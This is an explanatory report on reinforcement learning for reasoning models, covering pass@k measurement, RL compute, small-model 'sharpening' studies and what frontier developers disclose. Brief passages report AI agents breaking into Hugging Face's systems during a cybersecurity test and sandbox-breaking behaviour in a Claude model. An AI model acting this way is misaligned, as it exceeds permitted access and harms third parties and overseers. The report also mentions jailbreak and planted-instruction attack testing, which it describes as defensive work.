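# Undisclosed reinforcement learning recipes at frontier AI developers, and whether small-model findings can be tested against them

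## How reasoning models are trained and what a full recipe would state

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made reasoning models well known, and DeepSeek's R1 followed within months. These models differ from earlier ones mainly in a late stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded.

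Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They publish little about how they run this stage. Most academic knowledge of it comes from small models, often with between one and thirty-odd billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), whose training researchers can inspect or repeat. Some researchers have used these models to make strong claims about what RL can and cannot add to a model's reasoning. It is hard to tell whether those claims transfer to frontier models while the recipes stay private.

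### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next token better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, using up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, reports pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens in just under four weeks, using 6,144 newer GB300 GPUs.

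Mid-training continues the same next-token training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics and code problems, and it deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The model at this point, before RL, is called the base model, although after this kind of mid-training it has already seen a good deal of step-by-step problem solving. Mid-training also affects what RL can do later. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks, at equal compute.

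The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate complete worked solutions. These solutions often come from another model, a practice called distillation. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Developers vary the order and number of steps. The Olmo team put a round of preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) between supervised fine-tuning and RL, while some researchers skip supervised fine-tuning and apply RL directly to the base model, which they call "zero" RL.

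The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where "verifiable" means that an automatic check determines whether an attempt succeeded. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and the model is trained to raise its average reward over all the problems. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the program must pass.

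### One RLVR update

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe their training in enough detail to follow a single update. Their main experiments train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They split their GPUs into generators, which run the model to write attempts at the problems, and trainers, which update its parameters.

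The generators take 48 problems and write 16 attempts at each, 768 in all. Each attempt can use up to 12,288 tokens for thinking and another 2,048 for the solution. The checker scores every attempt, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. A common variant also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.

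The trainers adjust the parameters so that tokens in correct attempts become a little more probable and those in wrong attempts a little less, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so a good reasoning step in a failed solution loses probability along with the bad ones. A cap on the ratio between new and old token probabilities discourages large changes. The trainers then send the new parameters to the generators, and the cycle repeats. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 such training steps.

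If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. So in this form of RLVR, the model learns only from problems it currently solves sometimes but not always. Which problems those are depends on the base model and the choice of tasks, which is one reason a figure for RL compute doesn't explain much on its own.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a problem is correct, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers use large values of k to find out which problems a model can solve at all, rather than how well it does on a typical attempt.

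Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy answer. The standard remedy comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. Averaging over the problems gives the score for the test. (The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is biased: on average it comes out too low.)

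Now take an invented test with one easy and one hard problem, and give a model 512 attempts at each, before and after RL.

| | Easy problem, correct of 512 | Hard problem, correct of 512 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 64 | 4 | 6.6% | 96.9% |
| After RL | 384 | 0 | 37.5% | 50.0% |

At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, and the RL-trained model scores far higher because it solves the easy problem reliably. At k = 256 reliability matters little. Before RL, there is about a 6% chance that 256 attempts drawn from the 512 miss all four correct solutions to the hard problem, so that problem scores 94%. After RL it scores zero, so the model scores higher overall before RL than after.

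Real models show milder versions of this. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems. Before RL, it scored 10.2% at pass@1 and 69.1% at pass@256. After 450 steps, pass@1 rose to 28.3% and pass@256 fell to 63.9%. Researchers disagree on what such a crossing implies about a model's abilities.

The measure has weaknesses. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve. At that k, the formula can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, so the estimate loses the benefit of extra attempts where the comparison is most interesting. Correct mathematics answers can also be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula also assumes the attempts are independent.

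Pass@k also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, since more varied attempts make at least one success more likely. Pass@k curves are therefore hard to compare when their temperatures aren't reported.

### Two units of RL compute

RL compute is the computation that the RL stage takes, including the writing of all those attempts. One unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The usual rule is 2 FLOP per parameter for each token that the model generates and 6 for each token it trains on. (In a model such as Beam, which switches on only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

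If an RL run trained once on every token it generated, generation would make up a quarter of the FLOP. *Divergent Paths* (2026) gives a detailed account of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model in which generation took 89%. That run discarded every group of attempts with identical rewards, and its generation count includes the FLOP used to process the text that the model was given before it wrote.

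The other unit is the GPU-hour, one chip working for one hour. GPU-hours are easier to count than FLOP, but the amount of computation in each depends on the chip. Converting them to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that peak that the run achieves. Epoch AI does this conversion for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying that rate by 3,600 seconds per hour, 140,000 hours and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 30% is a guess based on other large-scale training, and Nvidia generated the attempts with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. The result should therefore carry a margin of error of at least a factor of two.

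Utilisation tends to be lower in RL because generating text uses these chips inefficiently. In pretraining, the whole document is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel, and each parameter it fetches from memory is used for all of them. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every new token of an attempt, and its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Running many attempts together helps until memory fills up. But attempts differ in length, and a few very long ones can leave the other chips idle, a problem that *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes for models with long reasoning. Running generation and training at the same time recovers part of the loss.

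*Thomson* (2026), which accounts for compute stage by stage under the European Union's guidelines for general-purpose AI, estimates utilisation at 85% for continued pretraining, 35% for a first RL stage and 56% for a second. On those figures, a GPU-hour of continued pretraining performs about 2.4 times as many FLOP as a GPU-hour of the first RL stage. The exact ratio is unreliable because the estimates come from runs with a smaller model and the 35% has a margin of 16.5 points. The 85% is also so far above the 41% that Ettinger and colleagues report for pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model that the two figures probably measure different things.

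The gap between GPU-hours and FLOP grows with the size of the run. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for RL over four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. If all of them ran throughout, that is roughly 7 million GPU-hours, compared with about 4 million for pretraining. Readers can't tell from these two numbers whether RL also took more FLOP without knowing the utilisation of the RL stage.

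### What a full recipe states

A recipe is everything someone would need to repeat a training run. Its contents fall into four categories, each of which lets an outsider answer a different question.

- RL compute, together with the algorithm and settings that used it: FLOP or GPU-hours, the type of chip, the utilisation, the number of updates and attempts, and whether the total covers generation and trial runs. This tells an outsider whether the frontier run falls within the range where a small study measured its effect, or far beyond it.
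- Data and tasks: how many problems, of what kind and difficulty, from where, and how the reward works. With this one can judge whether a high test score reflects general skill or practice on near-identical problems.
- Base model: its size, its pretraining and mid-training data, any distillation from other models, and its scores before RL (best of all, the model itself). This answers how much of the final ability was there before RL began.
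- Evaluation settings: temperature, token limit, number of attempts, and the harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including any tools. These show whether a gap between two scores comes from the models or from the way someone tested them.

The third item causes problems even in open research. Most RLVR studies start from open-weight models, whose final parameters anyone can download but whose training data are private. Ettinger and colleagues warn that these data may contain test problems, which is known as contamination. Experimenters have found that when a base model is contaminated, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers. The Olmo team released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage, partly so that others could rule out contamination.

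### What would count as a test of transfer

A small-model finding transfers if it also holds for frontier models. Testing this requires the finding to imply something about a frontier model that someone outside the company can observe.

One claim is that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions that its base model could already reach. This cannot be tested without a limit on the number of attempts, because, as Yue and colleagues concede, even random tokens would hit on a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. With a named set of problems and a limit of 256 attempts at each, the claim predicts that a frontier model's base version will match or beat the finished model at pass@256. The test takes only a few hundred attempts per problem from each version, but outsiders cannot run it without access to the base version.

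It is not safe to assume that findings from small models transfer to large ones. Khatri and colleagues found that, even within a single team's experiments, RL methods that look better at small compute budgets can perform worse at large ones. Repeating the small studies at full size is also impractical. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) call systematic sweeps over pretraining and RL compute prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, and they study chess-playing models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters instead.

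Researchers also need the recipe to tell why a prediction failed. If a frontier model did beat its base version at pass@256, the finding might be wrong for large models, or it might hold for plain RLVR, but the developer had also used distillation, which can teach a model solutions that its base version lacked.

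## What small-model studies found and what they predict for frontier models

The best-known claim about the limits of RLVR comes from a study first released in April 2025 by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They concluded that RLVR makes a model reach correct solutions more reliably but does not give it solutions that its base model lacked, an effect researchers often call "sharpening". Other teams have since reported training runs that did more than sharpen. Most of the disagreement is about models far smaller than those at the frontier.

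### Where the base model catches up

Most of the comparisons use models that other teams had already trained and released. The mathematics comparisons start from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Those for code and image problems mostly start from 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, plus one 14-billion-parameter coding model. Yue and colleagues ran six mathematics tests, three code tests and two visual ones. In the mathematics tests, both versions of each model got the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

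The RL-trained models led at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually went ahead. On the Minerva test, where answers are often formulas and so hard to guess, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two of the strongest trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led their base models by nearly 30% at k = 1 on the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year), but fell behind at high k.

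The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model was already likely to write them. But this analysis covers only two AIME problems, which is weak evidence for their statement that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

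The crossing is also less uniform than the summary of the study suggests. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six different RL algorithms. On the 821 held-out problems mentioned earlier, the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% at pass@256, three of them slightly above the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six scored above the base model's 96.2%, though by little more than a point at most. The clear loss after 450 steps, described earlier, built up gradually. In that run, coverage (the share of problems a model can solve at all) barely changed at first, with pass@256 at 68.3% after 150 steps, and then shrank, with pass@256 at 66.6% after 300.

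By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above its base model along the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues explain on the project's website that RL learns from the model's own attempts. If the base model has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance of writing a correct solution, millions of attempts may produce one. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, RL will almost certainly have no success to reinforce. Distillation avoids this problem because the teacher provides the solution, so the student doesn't have to find it.

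Yue and colleagues deny making the stronger claim that RL can never go beyond the base model, and they say that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. The summary in their conference slides covers only "current RLVR in the open-source community", but other people have often quoted the finding without that limit.

### Objections to pass@k as a measure of ability

One objection is that the base model's successes at high k may be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would be right about once per problem. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. If so, counting right answers that the base model reached through wrong reasoning biases the comparison at high k against the trained model.

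Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to settle much. The base models also caught up on code, which is better evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

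Another objection, raised by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, is that RL makes a model's attempts resemble one another, so each additional attempt adds less. A base model with more varied attempts can then have the higher pass@k at large k even if RL did teach the other model something new. Yue and colleagues partly answered this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random, token by token, as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. However, a model can vary its wording without varying its approach, so the objection still has some force. A fall in pass@256 shows that the trained model solves fewer problems by repeated sampling, though it may have learned something that this measure misses.

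### The nearest thing to a direct test

Yue and colleagues added a comparison of a pair of larger models to the October 2025 version of their study, and their explanation of how they chose the pair shows why such tests are hard. OpenAI has not released the base model of o1. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B went through supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning as well as RL, so comparing its first and last versions would not isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by applying RL directly to an available base model. Yue and colleagues had earlier announced a plan to test it, but running it themselves proved too slow for hundreds of attempts per problem.

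Yue and colleagues settled on Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French developer Mistral, and Mistral Medium 3, the model it was trained from. Mistral had trained Magistral Medium with RL alone, without distilling from an existing reasoning model, and it sold online access to both models, so Yue and colleagues could test them without the weights. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), Magistral Medium solved about 7 more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME than Mistral Medium 3 did, and about 8 more on the 2025 AIME. The gap narrowed steadily as k increased. Yue and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and conclude that their finding currently holds for near-frontier reasoning models.

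The result fits sharpening, but it is weaker evidence than the small-model results because the gap narrowed without the curves crossing. Some narrowing was bound to happen whether or not RL taught the model anything new, since both curves flatten as they approach the maximum of 30 problems. According to Mistral's *Magistral Small 2506*, a model page that also lists scores for the larger model, Magistral Medium gets 73.6% on the 2024 AIME in a single attempt. On average, that leaves it about 8 problems to gain from further attempts, while the starting model has about 15. A test hard enough that neither version came near the maximum score would be more informative.

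The size of the gap at k = 1 is also uncertain. Mistral announced a gain of nearly 50% on the 2024 AIME. If that means percentage points, the gain is 14 or 15 problems, twice what Yue and colleagues measured. The difference would then have to come from how the two teams ran the test.

Mistral Medium 3 is not quite a base model in the sense used here either, since Mistral had already trained it to follow instructions. Comparing it with Magistral Medium shows what the last stage of training added. Mistral has not published the model's size, so outsiders can't tell where the pair falls between a 32-billion-parameter model and today's largest. Magistral Medium was near the frontier in mid-2025, well over a year ago.

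### Training runs that moved the boundary

Critics of the sharpening view often cite Nvidia's ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a broad mixture of tasks and reported that it solved problems that its base model failed at every attempt. Training ran for more than 2,000 steps, over four times as many as in the longest run that Yue and colleagues carried out themselves. In their runs, coverage shrank as training continued, so if both results are right, something in the ProRL recipe other than length, such as the range of tasks, must have reversed the trend.

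Whether a problem seems solvable only by the RL-trained model depends heavily on how many attempts the base model gets. Another Nvidia team had reported that its RL-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, solved four AIME problems that its starting model failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. Random guessing would also produce a correct AIME answer about five times in 5,120 attempts, but Yue and colleagues published a correct chain of reasoning for each problem.

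Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to move the boundary of what a model can solve. RLVR gives no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails, so a model can't learn from problems just out of its reach.

The method runs in rounds. Each round starts by giving the current model 256 attempts at each training problem, on each of three random seeds, and recording how many attempts it takes to reach the first success. The method then selects twenty problems: ten that the model solves only after a little over 32 attempts, and ten that are just too hard for it to solve within 256. A teacher model writes structured solutions to these, and the model learns to imitate them through brief supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary RL follows, on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not impossible for the model.

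After three rounds on each of five 7- or 8-billion-parameter models, average pass@256 on MATH500 and two years of the AIME was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Plain RLVR on the same models lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues.

The curriculum result is therefore less of a contradiction than its title implies. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends what a model can solve, and this method includes some distillation. Surprisingly little was needed, since twenty problems a round is far too few to teach much mathematics. The teacher's instructions asked for self-reflection and for exploring several paths, so the students may have picked up a more varied way of working, which by itself would raise pass@256. The main comparison, between the base model, plain RLVR and the full method, doesn't separate the effect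 of the teacher's solutions from the effect of the RL that followed.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

The studies so far compare scores at different values of k. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines what the gain at k = 1 consists of. Outcome RL is RL that rewards only a correct final answer. Every test has a token limit, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. A model can therefore score higher just by answering in fewer tokens.

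Suppose a base model finishes half of its attempts within the limit and is right in 80% of those, for a score of 40%. After RL it finishes 90% and is still right in 80%, so it now scores 72%. The whole gain of 32 points comes from finishing, and the model is no better at reasoning once it finishes. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts that add up exactly:

- Finishing is the part due to answering within the limit more often.
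- Reliability is the part due to being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the score on problems where the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped. The subtraction removes most of what chance alone would produce.

Yang applied this to 20 released RL models, comparing each with the model it started from. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning, unlike most of those in the study by Yue and colleagues. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the starting models often ran out of tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Extra tokens gave the starting models much of the same benefit. On the problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

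Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under limits that their starting models could comfortably meet. Reliability on physics problems rose in all sixteen, by about 3 points on average. They had trained mostly on mathematics, so RL produced a real improvement that carried over to another subject. Reach was small, at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets and 0.3 points on average for physics. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and about five held up when Yang resampled the models or read the solutions.

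This bears on ProRL because a later version, ProRL v2, is among the 20. On physics, at its training limit of 8,000 tokens, ProRL v2's entire gain came from finishing more of its answers. A long RL run can therefore produce a large gain without the model becoming able to solve new problems in the subjects tested. This doesn't refute the original ProRL report, because Yang tested only physics and mathematics, and ProRL's training covered other kinds of task.

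Using only eight attempts counts in favour of Yang's conclusion, because a model is much more likely to fail eight times than 256 times, which should make reach look larger. The requirement that the starting model finish all eight attempts is a more serious worry. It excludes hard problems on which the model runs out of tokens from counting towards reach, and new ability might show on those problems. To check for this, Yang looked for the decisive steps of the trained models' solutions in the starting models' unfinished attempts, and found all but 1 of 57. Only two of the 20 models have more than 7 billion parameters, which also limits the findings.

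### Model sizes and training budgets

| Study | Parameters | RL training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Own runs: up to 450 steps on 2,000 problems; also released models | Base model usually level or ahead at high k |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | More than 2,000 steps, many kinds of task | Trained model solves problems that the base never does |
| Cai and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | Three rounds, each with twenty teacher-solved problems | Pass@256 up 9.8 points |
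| Yang | 1.5 to 32 billion | 20 released models with different budgets | Reach of at most 2.1 points |

Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem in their own runs, so 450 steps come to about 460,000 attempts. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used about 5.7 million, roughly twelve times as many, on a model of similar size. None of the runs in the table has a budget close to the one Reflection reports for Beam. The studies vary model size far more than they vary the amount of RL, and the claims about frontier models depend on both.

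LUMOS (October 2026) finds that RLVR's advantage narrows as models grow from 7 to 32 billion parameters. This may be because larger models already do most of what RL would teach them, because the tests are too easy to show the gain, or because the RL budget doesn't grow with the model, which leaves larger models with less training relative to their size. Only the first explanation would give a reason to expect RL to matter less at the frontier, where developers can make the tasks harder and the budget larger.

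### Predictions for a frontier model

The table lists a prediction for each finding, where "finished" means the model after its RL stage.

| Finding | Prediction | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The base model catches up at high k (Yue and colleagues) | The base model matches or beats the finished model at pass@256, on a test where neither is close to 100% | Base weights, or paid access to the base model; a statement of what training separates the two |
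| Coverage shrinks as RL continues (Yue and colleagues) | From one checkpoint to the next, pass@1 rises and pass@256 falls | Intermediate checkpoints, with the RL compute spent by each |
| Long RL on varied tasks extends coverage (ProRL) | Later checkpoints solve problems on which the base model fails all 256 attempts | The same checkpoints and compute figures, plus the task list |
| A few teacher solutions extend coverage (Cai and colleagues) | Pass@256 rises across stages that use another model's solutions, and not across stages of RL alone | Checkpoints before and after each stage; the sources of the training data |
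| Gains are finishing and reliability (Yang) | With ample tokens, problems that the base model got wrong eight times out of eight add no more than about 2 points to pass@1 | Base weights or access, control over the token limit, and the text of the attempts |
| The advantage narrows with size (LUMOS) | Within one model family, RL adds less to the larger models | Base and finished versions at several sizes, with the RL compute for each |

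The predictions in the second and third rows contradict each other, so checkpoints from a single frontier run would count against at least one of them. These two predictions also depend most on RL compute. A fall in pass@256 over the first 1% of a run would be weak evidence about the rest of the run, and without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell how far into the run a checkpoint was taken.

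The first prediction is the easiest to check. Giving both versions 256 attempts at each of 821 problems would take about 420,000 attempts, which is a lot of text but much less than a training run. The test needs to be larger than the AIME, where one problem is worth more than 3 points and a real difference of 2 points could not be detected. The problems also have to be new to both versions, since a base model that has seen the answers will do too well at high k.

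The result would be more informative if the base model caught up with the finished model. The sharpening view would then have survived a test at the frontier, even if the developer had mixed in other methods, because those methods should only have helped the finished model. If the finished model stayed well ahead, outsiders would need the list of training data to tell whether distillation had produced the lead.

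The table omits their finding that the six RL algorithms performed about equally well. Such rankings can change with compute, so a near-tie after a few hundred steps on a 7-billion-parameter model does not definitely predict which algorithm a frontier developer should prefer.

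## What frontier developers publish about their reinforcement learning

Testing any of these predictions takes information or access that only the developer can give. Frontier developers' main publication with a model is the system card (or model card), which mostly covers safety tests and safeguards. The European Union's AI Act also requires them to publish a summary of the training data. OpenAI has published both for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, along with a post about pauses in its training.

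### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about 250,000 characters long. Its section on data and training has three short paragraphs, totalling roughly 1,000 characters, and only the first two are about training. In the first, OpenAI states that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. In the second, it explains that its reasoning models learn through RL to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. In the third, it warns that the scores shown for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores at launch.

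Hardly anything in the section is specific to Astra. The paragraph on RL describes OpenAI's reasoning models in general and would apply equally to o1. The section gives no compute figure or task list, and it doesn't identify the algorithm or base model.

OpenAI gives a little more detail in the card's safety sections. It trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, so that the model would resist malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. It also attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in how it grades the model during RL. These details suggest a broader RL stage than the plain RLVR of the small-model studies, although OpenAI doesn't say how the training was divided among safety, mathematics, code and other work.

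The safety sections also include a useful disclosure about tests. For one group of jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into giving forbidden help, OpenAI states that half the prompts in each test came from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not practised against that source. The training section has no similar statement about mathematics or coding tests.

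Evaluation settings can easily distort a score, even when the developer runs the evaluation itself. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation, according to the card's change log.

### The training runs that OpenAI paused

OpenAI revealed more about how it organises its RL in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about safety published two days before Astra's release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. According to the post, the company kept certain larger RL runs, which were for future versions of Astra, on hold for longer. It restarted one of them, "the large frontier RL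 run", on 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The post gives dates but no sizes, so it doesn't help in estimating the compute. It does show that a single figure for "Astra's RL compute" would need a definition, because it could cover only the run that produced the released model or also the experiments that led up to it.

It also shows that OpenAI planned more large-scale RL for Astra after releasing the September version. An outsider who tested that version would see only one point in a longer process, so a result about whether coverage shrinks as RL continues might not hold for the next version.

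### Astra's EU summary of training content

The EU summary is a form with fixed questions. OpenAI's completed version, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is seven pages long and doesn't mention reinforcement learning. It is still more useful than the system card for thinking about transfer, because it includes some information about the base model and distillation.

OpenAI states that Astra is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which rules out its being simply an older model with more RL. However, the summary doesn't give the new model's size or its scores before RL. OpenAI adds that the same disclosures apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so it could apparently release a version of Astra with far more RL under the same summary.

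The form offers three bands for the amount of training text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the highest band. Reflection's Beam would fall in the same band, and so would a model trained on ten times as much text as Beam.

The most informative answer is about synthetic data, which is training data written by AI models. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources. It also used specialised internal models and models from other companies, which may have produced data such as examples of reasoning and coding. Since OpenAI trains its reasoning models with RL, Astra probably learned in part from the outputs of models already trained with RL.

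What this means for a test of sharpening depends on when OpenAI used the data, and the form has no field for the training stage. There are two possibilities:

- If the synthetic data went into pretraining or mid-training, Astra's base model may already have contained some of what RL had taught earlier models. It could then match the finished Astra at pass@256 even if RL had extended what those earlier models could solve.
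- If the data went into supervised fine-tuning after that, the finished model could beat its base version because of distillation, and RL might get the credit.

Under the first possibility, a base model that caught up at high k would be weaker evidence for the sharpening view, because earlier RL would have helped that model. To interpret either outcome, outsiders would need to know which stage of training used the older models' outputs.

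OpenAI's summary comes closest to describing RL tasks in a free-text field for other sources of data. There, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks, for example by working with experienced professionals on data that represents real knowledge work. This data could consist of tasks for the model to attempt, each with a way of grading the result, or finished examples for it to imitate. OpenAI also trains on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, subject to users' settings. Codex sessions would be a natural source of realistic programming tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say in the summary whether it used them that way.

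The dates in the summary help a little with contamination. OpenAI crawled web pages until about May 2026 and gives 6 August as the latest date for any of the data. If that is accurate, a test written after 6 August can't have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI also raises concerns about contamination in *Path to Astra*. After Astra scored 100% on one cybersecurity test, the company built a replacement from 20 vulnerabilities made public between June and August. They became public after the web crawl ended, though some may predate the last of the other data.

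### Why the EU form leaves out RL

The form's structure suits people who want to know whether a developer used their work. It divides training data by source: public datasets, licensed material, other private datasets, crawled web pages, users, AI models and anything else. It then covers how the developer respected rights holders' requests not to use their content and removed illegal material. The answers can be very general. For private datasets from third parties, OpenAI writes only that they span "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

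RL data fits poorly into this scheme. The developer can write the tasks itself or buy them from a vendor, and the model generates the attempts, so RL may not use any publisher's text. The form has no field for task difficulty, the reward, the number of attempts or the RL compute.

Measuring data in tokens also makes RL look small. Suppose a developer has one million tasks, and each takes 1,000 tokens to state. That is 1 billion tokens, or 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token training set. If the model makes 16 attempts at each task and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 160 billion tokens in one pass through the tasks. The tasks would add almost nothing to the size reported on the form, and developers may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the size estimate, which might exclude the attempts too.

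Every developer that uses the form gets the same questions, so the gap isn't unique to OpenAI. Any compute figures that EU regulators receive are confidential.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They came out in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the system card and found no meaningful differences between its summary of the training and those in earlier cards.

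The earlier cards contain little about training. According to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the June 2026 card for those two models is 319 pages long. The contents list shows that its section on training data and process takes up less than a page, on page 12. The training section of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card opens by describing "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

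Anthropic gives some outsiders early access to its models. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to thezvi, METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing the predictions about coverage during RL would require this kind of access to more than one version of a model.

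Google splits its disclosures about its Argon model between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by thezvi. He writes that the model card lists the usual data sources and typical types of method. Google names the hardware, its own TPU chips, and the training software, JAX and ML Pathways, but the type of chip alone is not enough to work out the RL compute.

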